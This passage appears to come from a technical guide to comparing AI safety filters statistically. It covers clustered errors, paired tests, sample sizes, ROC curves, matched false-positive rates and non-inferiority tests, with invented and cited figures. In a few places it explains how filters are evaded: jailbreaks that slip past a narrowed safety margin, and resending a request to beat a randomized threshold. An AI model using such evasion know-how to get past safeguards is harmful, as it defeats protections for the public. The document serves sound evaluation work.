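If the versions of a request behave independently, the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. If they always behave identically, each cluster counts as a single item. Miller found that, for single models' scores, the clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which repeats each math question in several languages, and 3.05 times on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage.

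A shortcut is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

Design effect = 1 + (average cluster size − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

The intra-cluster correlation is 0 when items in the same cluster are no more alike than items from different clusters, and 1 when items in the same cluster are identical. Suppose the 1,000 invented items were really 100 requests in ten versions each, and the differences between the filters had an intra-cluster correlation of 0.2. The design effect would be 2.8, so the 1,000 items would give about as much precision as 357 independent ones. The standard error would rise from 1.04 to about 1.75 points, and p would rise from 0.004 to about 0.09.

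Corrections in real studies can be larger. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts and at first treated them as independent. The design effect was 5.15, so the responses were worth about 1,716 independent ones, and the confidence intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide. All the main effects kept their direction when the study compared whole prompts.

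Clustering matters in a comparison of two filters only if the differences between their scores cluster. If both filters catch every version of one request and miss every version of another, their scores are heavily clustered but the differences are all zero. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the clustering of differences between nine pairs of similarly ranked language models, using the 14 subjects of one test as clusters. The median design effect was 1.88, but for one pair it was 31.5, because the gap between those two models came mostly from a few subjects. A filter trained to stop one kind of attack could easily produce a similar pattern.

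Choosing the clusters takes judgement. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts each prompt in one cluster with all its paraphrases and every answer the model gave to them. This is also a sensible default for a benchmark of disguised requests. But the items in *BELLS-O* share 13 attack techniques as well, and a candidate filter that learned to decode one kind of disguise would improve on that technique across hundreds of requests, which clustering by request would hide.

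Clustering by technique instead leaves only 13 clusters, which is too few for a reliable standard error. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50, and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. The best compromise is probably to cluster by request and report the discordant items separately for each technique.

Recording which request each item came from is much easier while making the variants than afterward. For benchmarks without such a record, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a way to find near-duplicates. The method links two items when their sets of three-word sequences overlap by at least half, and treats every chain of linked items as one cluster. It finds light rewordings but would miss a translation or an encoded copy, which shares no words with the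 original.

Software can also estimate the clustered error by resampling. It draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, until it has as many clusters as the benchmark, then recalculates the gain. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results gives the interval. The evalci library does this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question aren't independent.

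### How many items are enough

The number of harmful items needed depends on the smallest gain the team wants to detect and on how often the filters disagree. A simplified form of Miller's formula gives the number for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain at the 5% significance level:

n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

Here g is the true gain and d is the share of harmful items that are discordant, both written as fractions. The first number is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the chosen error rates. A small pilot run or the team's last comparison can supply a rough value for d. The formula gives:

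| True gain in recall | 6% of items discordant | 11% discordant | 28% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 180 | 340 | 870 |
| 3 points | 520 | 950 | 2,400 |
| 1 point | 4,700 | 8,600 | 22,000 |

Detecting a gain one-third as large takes about nine times as many items. The invented test, with 11% of its items discordant, was just large enough to detect a gain of three points. Miller's example similarly needs 969 questions to detect a difference of three points, and he suggests at least 1,000 for any new test. If the items are clustered, the team should multiply the number in the table by the design effect.

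The quick formula in evalci treats the two systems as independent, so it would give a sample size of about 2,400 items, compared with 950 from the paired formula. A simulation option in the library lets the user link the two systems' results.

*Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that is too small. The comparison involves a security tool with the same two-stage form as many AI safety filters. A scanner looks for vulnerabilities in websites, and a language model then reviews each alert and discards those it classifies as false. On 200 test cases, the scanner raised 70 correct alerts and 21 false ones.

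The study compared two prompts for the reviewing model. Both discarded 10 of the 21 false alerts, but the new prompt kept 54 correct alerts and the old one only 48, so the cascade reported 6.9 percentage points more of the 87 real vulnerabilities with the new prompt. This difference was not significant (p = 0.26), because only the new prompt was right in 13 cases and only the old one in seven. Even a 14 to 6 split of these 20 discordant cases would not have been significant. If the true split is 65 to 35, as in this sample, a test needs about 85 discordant cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

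Sun and colleagues' separate measure of false alerts was even less precise. The share discarded was 47.6%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 76%. They calculated that they would need about 200 false alerts to detect a ten-point improvement in this share, and they had 21. They fairly claim only "directional evidence", since the new prompt may well be better but this test couldn't show it.

By contrast, Majhi and colleagues found a larger difference between their own model, Mamba, and WildGuard. Mamba was right and WildGuard wrong on 1,962 of the 5,924 prompts, and the reverse was true on 130. No reasonable correction for clustering would overturn that result. But it doesn't show that Mamba is better in general, because they had trained it on jailbreaks from the same sources as the test and used WildGuard without modification. Between two versions of their support vector machine, the split was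 40 to 35 (p = 0.64), so there was no reason to prefer either for its accuracy.

One of their non-significant results combines two large differences in opposite directions. On a second set, of 3,196 harmful and 100 benign prompts, Mamba alone was right on 59 prompts and Meta's PromptGuard alone on 81 (p = 0.076). PromptGuard flagged every benign prompt, while Mamba correctly passed 58 of them. The split was therefore 58 to 0 for Mamba on benign prompts and 81 to 1 for PromptGuard on harmful ones. Majhi and colleagues warn that the two filters are not interchangeable. A team should always run McNemar's test separately on harmful and benign prompts.

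### Reading the discordant items

The invented test produced 110 discordant items, which one person could read in about a day. Statistics can't replace reading them, because McNemar's test treats every label as correct and every item as equally important.

Some of the labels may be wrong. Suppose a reader finds that 12 of the 70 items that only the candidate flagged, and two of the 40 that only the live filter flagged, are harmless. Removing those 14 items changes the split to 58 to 38, reduces the gain from three points to two, and raises p from 0.004 to about 0.04. The 12 items also become false positives for the candidate. In the study by Sun and colleagues, 21 of the 200 labels needed a further decision to settle a disagreement. The new prompt's net advantage was only six cases, so settling a few of those disagreements differently could have removed or doubled it.

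Reading the items can also show that one family of attacks accounts for the whole gain. Suppose the benchmark has a family of 40 items that use the same trick in different wording, and 35 of the candidate's 70 extra catches come from it. Outside that family, the live filter has 40 extra catches and the candidate has 35. If the team treats the family as one cluster and every other item as its own cluster, the standard error rises from 1.04 to about 3.5 points, and the three-point gain is no longer distinguishable from zero.

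The improvement on that trick may still be real and worth having, but it is a single improvement. It amounts to three points only because the team happened to store 40 versions of the trick. With four versions, the candidate would have looked slightly worse than the live filter.

Sun and colleagues found a pattern like this when they broke their results down by type of vulnerability. All ten false alerts that the new prompt discarded concerned SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. The prompt also discarded 13 of the 18 correct alerts for that type. It discarded no false alerts for the other three types, so the overall figure of 47.6% doesn't describe its performance on any of the four.

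A team can formally require a breakdown of results by category before accepting a change. *Mi-Memory* (2026), a paper on a memory system for AI assistants, requires a record of what happened on each question, a paired comparison, and a check that no category has got worse. For a safety filter, the last check may be too strict when categories are small, because chance differences on one or two items can lower a category's score.

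The 40 items that only the live filter caught deserve as much attention as the 70 that only the candidate caught, because the team would stop catching them if it switched. McNemar's test weights every lost catch equally, whether the item is a mild insult or instructions for making a nerve agent. If the candidate's gains are mostly insults and its losses include several requests about weapons, the team may reasonably keep the live filter despite a gain of three points and a p-value of 0.004.

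## Trading recall against false positives

A team can win a paired comparison on harmful items just by lowering the live filter's threshold, which makes the filter stricter but not better. To tell the difference, the team needs to compare the filters' recall at each false-positive rate.

### The ROC curve

A filter that produces scores has a different operating point at every threshold. To find them all, the team sorts the benchmark's items by score and lowers the threshold past one item at a time. Each harmful item raises recall by one step, and each benign item does the same to the false-positive rate. The plot of recall against the false-positive rate is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts where the filter flags nothing and ends where it flags everything. Random scores would give a straight diagonal line, while a good filter's curve climbs steeply at first because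 most of its highest scores belong to harmful items.

These are some points on the curve of an invented live filter:

| Threshold (invented) | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2% | 60% |
| 0.80 (in service) | 1% | 82% |
| 0.65 | 3% | 90% |
| 0.40 | 20% | 97% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Changing the threshold moves the filter along this curve. Recall and false positives rise or fall together, but the filter gets no better at telling harmful items from benign ones. Retraining can shift the curve itself, so that recall is higher at the same false-positive rate. People usually mean this kind of shift when they call a filter better, but a team can't distinguish it from a move along the curve using a single recall figure.

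### A six-point gain that is worth nothing

Suppose a candidate's developers report a recall of 88%, compared with 82% for the live filter. The candidate's false-positive rate is 2.5%, and the live filter's is 1%. The live filter could also flag more if the team lowered its threshold. Drawing a straight line between its points at 1% and 3% gives:

Live filter's recall at 2.5% = 82% + (2.5 − 1) / (3 − 1) × (90% − 82%) = 88%

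The gain is zero. The straight line is a safe assumption because the team could reach any point on it by mixing the two thresholds. If the curve bulges above the line, as real curves usually do, the live filter would have slightly more than 88% recall and the candidate would be slightly worse than the live filter.

In the invented service with 10 million requests a day, the candidate filter would catch 60 more harmful requests and flag about 150,000 more benign ones. That trade might be worth making, depending on how the team weighs the two kinds of error, but the team could have made the same trade without building a new filter.

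### Matching the false-positive rate

The remedy is to compare recall at the same false-positive rate:

1. Divide the benign items into a calibration set and a test set, keeping near-duplicates together.
2. Run the live filter on the calibration set at its usual threshold, and note the share of items it flags.
3. Set the candidate's threshold so that it flags the same share of the calibration set.
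4. Run both filters on the benign test set and the harmful items, and report both false-positive rates along with the difference in recall.

At 1% false positives, the candidate in the example might have a recall of 82%, which would confirm that it gains nothing. It might instead have 85%, a real gain of three points, or 78%, a loss of four, because two filters with the same recall at 2.5% false positives can differ widely at 1%. The team should therefore choose the false-positive rate that matters before the test, and ideally report recall at one or two other rates as well. If the candidate returns only a verdict, the team can't adjust it and should set the live filter's threshold to match the candidate's false-positive rate.

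The calibration set has to be separate from the test set because a threshold slightly overfits the items used to choose it. If the threshold falls just above the score of a borderline benign item, the filter avoids that false positive in the test but may flag similar requests in deployment.

The calibration set also has to be large. At a 1% rate, a threshold chosen on 1,000 benign items depends on roughly the ten highest scores, and the true false-positive rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. On the invented curve, a rate of 1.3% instead of 1% would raise recall by about one point, while a rate of 0.7% would lower it by about eight. Errors like these could easily hide a real three-point gain or create a false one. With 10,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.1 points. The team can include this uncertainty in its confidence interval by repeatedly redrawing the calibration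 set, resetting both thresholds and recalculating the difference.

### What the single-number scores hide

Many reports avoid choosing a false-positive rate by combining both errors into one number. Accuracy is the share of all items that the filter classifies correctly. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Both depend on the mix of harmful and benign items. The live filter and the candidate from the worked example show how much this matters. The benchmark here has 1,000 items of each kind, and the service has 1 harmful request in 10,000:

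| Invented figures | Live filter | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the benchmark | 90.5% | 92.8% |
| Accuracy in service | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| F1 on the benchmark | 0.896 | 0.924 |
| F1 in service | 0.016 | 0.007 |

The candidate scores higher than the other filter on both measures on the benchmark and lower on both in service, although neither filter has changed. Accuracy in service is also a poor guide by itself, because a filter that flagged nothing would score 99.99%. The candidate does only what a lower threshold would do, so the rise in F1 from 0.896 to 0.924 comes entirely from the choice of threshold.

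The area under the ROC curve avoids both problems. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so it doesn't depend on the mix of items or on any threshold. But it counts every part of the curve equally, including false-positive rates that no service would accept. The invented live filter has an area of about 0.970. The part of the curve below a 1% false-positive rate contributes only 0.006 of that area, and the part above 20% contributes 0.788.

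A filter can therefore have a larger area and be worse in practice. Suppose another candidate has a recall of 40% at a false-positive rate of 0.2%, 70% at 1%, 88% at 3% and 99% at 20%. Its area is about 0.976, slightly larger than the live filter's, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 12 points lower.

Only the range of low false-positive rates matters in deployment, because nearly all the traffic is benign. At a 20% false-positive rate, the hypothetical service would interrupt 2 million harmless requests a day. Recall at a fixed low false-positive rate is therefore a much better summary than the area under the curve, except for the first stage of a cascade.

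### The same threshold on a new model

Another limitation of the area under the curve is that it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by the same amount, the area stays the same, but many more benign items cross the threshold.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measured how often this happens when a developer updates the model that a filter reads. Each filter was a linear probe of the model's activations, with a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts. The study kept the probe and the threshold, replaced the model with a newer or further-trained version, and measured the errors again. It covered 16 model updates, two of them on two datasets, making 18 cases.

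The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than 90% in another. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. The area under the curve fell by only 0.0058 in that case, and no other case changed it by more.

Recall shows why this matters for an A/B test. The study tried the Mistral update on two sets of prompts, and also measured recall after resetting the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts again:

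| Prompts | Recall before the update | After, same threshold | After, threshold reset to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 35.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 71.3% | 89.4% | 62.6% |

With an unchanged threshold, the update appears to double recall on Aegis, but at a matched false-positive rate, recall falls on both sets. A team that retrains its filter and keeps the old threshold can misread its results in the same way, because a score of 0.8 from one version may not mean the same as 0.8 from the next.

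A team could also make the opposite error and reject a good update because recall fell. When version 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-tuned model replaced version 0.1, recall at the old threshold dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. But false positives almost disappeared and the area under the curve fell only from 0.9776 to 0.9733, so a lower threshold would probably recover much of the lost recall.

Most of these changes occurred because the updates moved the benign scores up or down and changed how widely they spread. These two effects alone accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 preregistered tests.

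The failure counts are less certain. The researchers set the cut-offs for a failure after seeing some of the scores, and they make no claim about deployed systems. Eight of the ten large increases came from the first half of the study, which mostly replaced base models with instruction-tuned ones. The second half used different kinds of update and a different input format, so the results don't show which of these explains the difference. Some of the smaller increases are also hard to distinguish from the ordinary error in setting a 1% threshold. On Aegis, only two of the seven updates made the threshold miss its 1% target by clearly more than this error. At a 5% target, which is easier to set precisely, six did.

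The problem is easy to detect and correct. Counting how many stored benign prompts scored above the old threshold identified 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, across all layers tested in the first half of the study. A rule based on the area under the curve identified 2% of them. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts returned the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine cases tested.

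The stored prompts must all be benign. When the researchers added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the 1,000, the threshold rose above the score of every benign prompt, and the probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. They chose those ten to do as much damage as possible, and ordinary labelling mistakes would usually do less. Still, a team should read the highest-scoring items in its calibration set before relying on it.

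Matching the false-positive rate on one kind of benign prompt doesn't match it on others. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged benign WildGuardMix prompts only 1.2 times as often as before, but it flagged the safe prompts in XSTest, which sound harmful, 2.2 times as often. The team should therefore match thresholds on ordinary requests, not on harmless requests that sound harmful.

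### A result that changed after matching

Failing to match operating points can also hide a real improvement. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, reproduced a study of how to recognise a language model's wrong answers. The original method accepts an answer only if the model's uncertainty falls at every step of its reasoning. Before the main runs, Cochran registered a prediction that a small trained classifier would accept fewer wrong answers than this method when both accepted the same share of answers. This share, called coverage, has to be equal for the same reason that false-positive rates do in a comparison of safety filters.

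The analysis code failed to keep coverage equal. One of the classifier's two inputs could take only six values, so many answers had tied scores, and the threshold let in whole blocks of them at once. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the original method accepted 59% of answers and the classifier accepted 87%. Cochran then rescored the stored results, making the classifier accept exactly as many answers as the original method and breaking ties at random:

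| Reduction in the share of accepted answers that were wrong | Coverage not matched | Coverage matched |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.1 points (−1.2 to 3.6) | 1.4 points (0.3 to 2.8) |
| MATH-500 | 11.9 points (−4.7 to 30.9) | 15.5 points (2.7 to 31.3) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The classifier showed a significant advantage on both tests after matching, but on neither before. Accepting more answers usually means accepting more doubtful ones, so the original comparison put the classifier at a disadvantage.

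The corrected result deserves a little less confidence than an ordinary preregistered one, because Cochran chose the rule for ties after discovering the error. But the rule doesn't use the correct answers, and he averaged the results over 100 random draws, so he had little room to favour the classifier. The small size of the MATH-500 test is a more serious weakness, because the matched comparison involves only about 22 accepted answers from each method.

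Safety filters that give coarse scores, such as a severity from 0 to 5, can have the same problem with ties. There may be no threshold that gives exactly the false-positive rate the team wants. The team can break ties at random for the comparison, as Cochran did, or adjust the other filter's threshold to match a false-positive rate the coarse filter can reach.

### Did Fable 5's biology filter improve?

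Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology filter cut fallbacks by 85%, but the change is hard to judge because Anthropic gave no figure for recall. It said only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Dual-use requests have both beneficial and harmful applications.

The number of fallbacks can't show whether the curve shifted, because harmful requests are too rare to affect it. The invented service, with its 1,000 harmful requests a day, could get the same reduction in two ways:

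| Invented filter | False-positive rate | Recall | Fallbacks per day | Harmful requests missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 10% | 99% | 1,000,890 | 10 |
| Old filter with a higher threshold | 1.5% | 90% | 150,885 | 100 |
| Retrained filter | 1.5% | 99% | 150,975 | 10 |

Both changes cut fallbacks by 85%, but one of them lets through ten times as many harmful requests as before.

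At least part of Anthropic's reduction probably came from a shifted curve. The company rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Changing a threshold would have required none of this. The launch version had also blocked almost all biology, including questions about lab results and symptoms, which should be fairly easy to tell apart from weapons research. If the new classifier still catches what it should, about 85% or more of the old fallbacks in the company's testing were false alarms, which left plenty of room for improvement.

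But the announcement also describes something closer to a move along the curve. Its diagram shows a boundary moving through a "safety margin", a band of very likely benign requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the same approach for the cybersecurity filter and adds that the margin helps against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may get requests in the margin past the filter without unblocking the harmful ones beyond it. With a narrower margin, the same jailbreak might unblock some harmful requests too. Recall could therefore stay the same on plainly worded harmful requests but fall on disguised ones, and the phrase "generally trigger" leaves unclear which kind the company tested.

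Later publications add little. In September, Anthropic reported that the filter flags benign requests about elementary biology and medicine 85% less often. The August figure was also 85%, but the September one is closer to a change in the false-positive rate because it counts only benign requests. However, these are probably the easiest benign requests to recognise. The announcement gives no recall for the biology filter either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Its table of contents lists tests of the coverage and robustness of the cybersecurity safeguards, but no equivalent sections for biology.

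In June, by contrast, Anthropic said that a new cybersecurity classifier blocked one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. It also said the classifier would flag benign coding requests more often, but not how much more often. A high catch rate on one technique is fairly easy to achieve if the filter can flag many more other requests.

Anthropic has published both numbers for a different safeguard, in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, this monitor finds 78% of the potentially harmful Fable 5 conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures describe an operating point, so another monitor could be compared with this one at the same false-positive rate. The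 78% isn't quite recall, though, because it excludes harmful conversations that the expensive classifier missed.

Anthropic could settle the question for the biology filter by comparing the two classifiers at the same fallback rate. It would raise the launch classifier's threshold until it also produced 85% fewer fallbacks on the same mostly benign traffic, then run both versions on a fixed set of harmful and dual-use requests, some of them disguised. If the new classifier caught more of these requests, the difference would be the gain from retraining.

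## What it means for a new filter to dominate the old one

A candidate dominates the live filter if it is at least as good on both recall and false-positive rate, and better on at least one. Economists call this a Pareto improvement. A team can choose such a candidate without deciding how many false alarms an extra catch is worth. But a candidate may dominate at the two thresholds a team tested and do worse at others, or dominate on the benchmark as a whole and do worse on one kind of harm.

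### At one operating point

The weakest claim compares one threshold of each filter. The invented live filter has a recall of 82% at a 1% false-positive rate, so a candidate with 85% at 1% dominates it. A candidate with 85% at 2% does not, because it also flags more benign items. The live filter doesn't dominate that candidate either, even with a lower threshold:

| Invented operating point | False-positive rate | Recall |
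|---|---|---|
| Live filter, threshold 0.80 | 1% | 82% |
| Candidate | 2% | 85% |
| Live filter, threshold 0.65 | 3% | 90% |
| Even mixture of the live filter's two thresholds | 2% | 86% |

The last row does dominate the candidate, and it needs no new filter. For each request, the service flips a fair coin and applies the 0.80 threshold on heads and the 0.65 threshold on tails. Half the benign requests then have a 1% chance of being flagged and half have a 3% chance, which averages 2%. Recall likewise averages 86%.

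Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, prove the general result. If the coin picks the lower threshold with probability w, then:

False-positive rate = (1 − w) × 1% + w × 3%

Recall = (1 − w) × 82% + w × 90%

As w goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves along the straight line between the two points. Joining a filter's best points with such lines gives the upper edge of their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. Provost and Fawcett show that no operating point below this edge is the best choice under any measure that rewards higher recall and fewer false positives. A candidate filter therefore has to beat the lines between the live filter's points as well as the points themselves.

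The 14 filters that Harsh and colleagues tested show how much this can matter. Their figures for recall and precision imply the following false-positive rates:

| Filter | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 12% | 45% |
| GuardReasoner | 22% | 51% |
| DynaGuard | 24% | 67% |

None of the other 13 filters dominates GuardReasoner. But a service that sent a random 82% of its requests to DynaGuard and the rest to ShieldGemma would have a recall of about 63% at GuardReasoner's false-positive rate. The paper's error charts imply higher false-positive rates for all three filters, but even with those rates, the mixture's recall is about 12 points higher than GuardReasoner's.

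Few services would want to run such a mixture. An attacker whose request scores between the two thresholds could resend it until the random choice let it through, so the recall of the invented mixture would fall back towards 82% against anyone persistent. A single threshold between 0.65 and 0.80 would usually do about as well without this weakness. The mixture is mainly useful for showing what the live filter can already achieve.

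Davis and Goadrich (2006) caution in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that picking the best points for the hull amounts to building a new classifier. The team should therefore choose the points on separate tuning data and then measure them on the test items.

### Along the whole curve

A stronger claim is that the candidate has at least as much recall as the live filter at every false-positive rate, and more at some, so its ROC curve never falls below the live filter's. This is useful because services change their thresholds, for example during a wave of attacks, and a candidate that dominates in this way stays at least as good wherever the team sets the limit on false positives. Provost and Fawcett plot three classifiers, each best at a different limit, and conclude that one classifier is better outright only if it dominates everywhere.

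Real curves often cross, but some crossings don't matter for a safety filter. If the live filter overtakes the candidate only at false-positive rates above 20%, the crossing won't affect any service. A team can reasonably claim dominance over a stated range of false-positive rates, such as 0.2% to 3%, if it chose the range before seeing the results.

Some teams plot precision against recall instead, because precision shows the burden of false alarms when harmful items are rare. Davis and Goadrich prove that, for a fixed number of harmful and benign items, one curve dominates another on the ROC plot if and only if it dominates on the precision-recall plot. This is because, at equal recall, both filters have the same number of true positives. The filter with the lower false-positive rate has fewer false positives, so a larger share of its flags are correct, and the same reasoning works in reverse.

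A filter's ROC curve doesn't depend on the proportion of harmful items. By the theorem, then, if a candidate's curve dominates the live filter's on the benchmark, the candidate's precision is at least as high at any given recall and at every base rate, provided the items are of the same kind as those in the benchmark.

The theorem applies to whole curves, so a team that uses it to compare single points can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose a candidate filter has a recall of 90% at a false-positive rate of 1.05%. In the invented service, its precision is 0.85%, compared with 0.81% for the live filter. The candidate has better precision and recall, but it doesn't dominate because it flags about 5,000 more benign requests a day. At a single operating point, the definition of dominance has to use the false-positive rate rather than precision.

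On the precision-recall plot, a straight line between two thresholds also gives the wrong precision for a mixture of them. The live filter's precision is 0.81% at one threshold and 0.30% at the other. The midpoint is 0.56%, but an even mixture of the two has a precision of only 0.43%. In an extreme example from Davis and Goadrich, joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.50, when the correct value is 0.031.

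When the curves cross, one filter can have the larger area on the ROC plot while the other has the larger area on the precision-recall plot. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positive and 2,000 negative items. The first classifier has a smaller area than the second on the ROC plot (0.813 against 0.875) but a much larger area on the precision-recall plot (0.514 against 0.038), because it ranks more than half of the positive items very highly.

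### In every harm category

The strictest of these claims is that the candidate does at least as well in every category of harm. The invented candidate from the paired test, which raised recall from 82% to 85% on 1,000 harmful items, might have these results:

| Invented category | Items | Live filter catches | Candidate catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 400 | 320 (80%) | 352 (88%) |
| Hate speech | 300 | 240 (80%) | 255 (85%) |
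| Cyberattacks | 200 | 168 (84%) | 171 (85.5%) |
| Biological weapons | 100 | 92 (92%) | 72 (72%) |
| **All** | **1,000** | **820 (82%)** | **850 (85%)** |

The candidate gains three points overall but loses 20 on biological weapons. The overall gain also depends on how many items the team collected in each category. If the four categories counted equally, the live filter would score 84% and the candidate 82.6%. A candidate that scores higher in every category would also score higher overall under any mix of them.

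On the benchmark used by Harsh and colleagues, Nvidia's Nemotron filter dominates WildGuard overall, with a recall of 77% against 74% and a false-positive rate of about 31% against 33%. Yet WildGuard has higher recall in four of the eight categories, which are violence, self-harm, health misinformation and hate speech (81% against 71% for hate speech). Nemotron's largest advantage is in profanity, where its recall is 85% against 56%. A teenagers' service that is worried about self-harm might sensibly prefer WildGuard despite its worse overall results.

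False positives need a similar breakdown. For example, a candidate could keep the overall false-positive rate at 1% while flagging far more questions from nurses and fewer from programmers.

### Turning the definition into a test

All these definitions refer to a filter's true error rates, which a benchmark only estimates. Two identical filters would often score slightly differently in a test, so a result of "better on both" could easily be due to chance. The team needs evidence that recall has risen and that the false-positive rate hasn't.

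No finite test can show that a rate hasn't risen at all, because a small enough rise could go undetected. The team therefore sets a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest increase it will still count as "no worse". The candidate passes if the data rule out a rise as large as the margin. This is slightly weaker than dominance, because the false-positive rate may still have risen by less than the margin.

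Spotify uses a rule of this kind for changes to its app. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, give the example of a change meant to increase music listening. The company releases such a change only if music listening rises significantly and podcast listening is shown not to have fallen by more than a set margin. The equivalent rule for a safety filter requires that recall rise significantly and that the false-positive rate be shown not to have risen by more than a set margin.

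The joint test doesn't require making each half stricter to account for running two tests, because the candidate must pass both. Suppose each half has a 5% error rate and the candidate's recall is really no better than the old filter's. The candidate then has at most a 5% chance of passing the recall half by luck, so its chance of passing both halves is also at most 5%, regardless of how it performs on the benign items. The same argument applies if recall has improved but the false-positive rate has risen by the full margin. If passing either half were enough, a correction would be necessary because the chance of a wrong decision could approach 10%.

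Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger and Hsu, in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, apply it to the approval of generic drugs, where the maker has to show that its version is practically equivalent to the brand-name drug, not just fail to find a difference between them.

Medical researchers also use the test for diagnostic tools, which make the same two kinds of error as filters. According to *A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints* (2019), a confirmatory study normally has to succeed on both sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate). *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons* (2021) combines the two using the intersection-union principle and sets a fixed minimum for each. In an A/B test, the live filter's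 results replace the fixed minimums.

The joint test gives a good candidate two chances to fail. If a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each half, and the two halves use separate items, it has only a 64% chance of passing both. Schultzberg and colleagues recommend dividing the permitted failure rate among the tests, so a team that wants 80% power overall should plan for 90% in each half.

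This becomes a serious problem if the team also requires non-inferiority in every harm category. Schultzberg and colleagues calculate that with ten independent requirements, each tested with 80% power, a change that meets all ten would pass every test less than 11% of the time. Each category would also need about 1,700 items to show that recall there hasn't fallen by two points, if 11% of its items are discordant.

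Spotify's full rule suggests a workable compromise. Besides the two requirements above, it blocks a release if any monitored measure gets significantly worse. The team divides the significance level for these alarms by the number of measures, so that chance alone seldom blocks a good change. In the invented example, suppose the live filter caught 22 biological weapons items missed by the candidate, and the candidate caught two missed by the live filter. The p-value would be about 0.00004, which would block the candidate under any reasonable correction for the number of measures.

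An alarm like this catches only large losses, and a category with few items can get much worse without setting it off. It is probably best to give the one or two most dangerous categories enough items for a non-inferiority test and to rely on alarms for the rest.

### The benign half, worked through

The invented candidate has already passed the recall half, with a gain of three points and a p-value of 0.004. The team also ran both filters on 5,000 benign items:

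| Invented test | Live filter flags | Live filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Candidate flags** | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| **Candidate passes** | 15 | 4,925 | 4,940 |
| **Total** | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |

The false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 1.2%. McNemar's test on the 25-to-15 split gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the difference isn't statistically significant, and many reports would say that false positives did not increase.

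The data don't support that conclusion. The standard error of the difference is √(40 − 10² / 5,000) / 5,000, or about 0.126 percentage points. The one-sided 95% upper bound is:

Upper bound = 0.2 + 1.645 × 0.126 = 0.41 points

If the margin is 0.1 points, the candidate is far from passing, because the test can't rule out a rise of 0.4 points. In the hypothetical service, a rise that large would interrupt 40,000 more benign requests a day, on top of the present 100,000.

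A rule that accepts any candidate without a significant increase in false positives is also easier to pass with a small test set. With 500 benign items and the same rates, only about four items would be discordant. Even if all four went against the candidate, the mid-p version of McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06, so almost any candidate would pass. The non-inferiority test is harder to pass with a small test set, because the confidence interval is wide and the candidate fails until the team collects more evidence.

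The number of benign items needed for 80% power, if the true difference is zero, is:

n = 6.18 × d / margin²

Here d is the share of benign items that are discordant, which is 0.8% in this test. The first number comes from the 80% power and the one-sided 5% error rate.

| Margin (points) | Extra benign flags per day at the margin (invented service) | Benign items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
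| 0.2 | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 49,000 |
| 0.05 | 5,000 | 198,000 |

The test with 5,000 items was therefore unlikely to meet a margin of 0.1 points, though it could have met one of about 0.3. Planning for 90% power, as the joint test requires, raises the number of items needed for the 0.1-point margin from 49,000 to about 69,000.

Adding items won't help a candidate pass if its true false-positive rate is 0.2 points higher than the live filter's, and will only make the failure clearer. If the true rate were 0.1 points lower, about 12,000 items would be enough. It therefore often makes sense to raise the candidate's threshold slightly before the test, giving up a little of the recall gain to make the benign half easier to pass.

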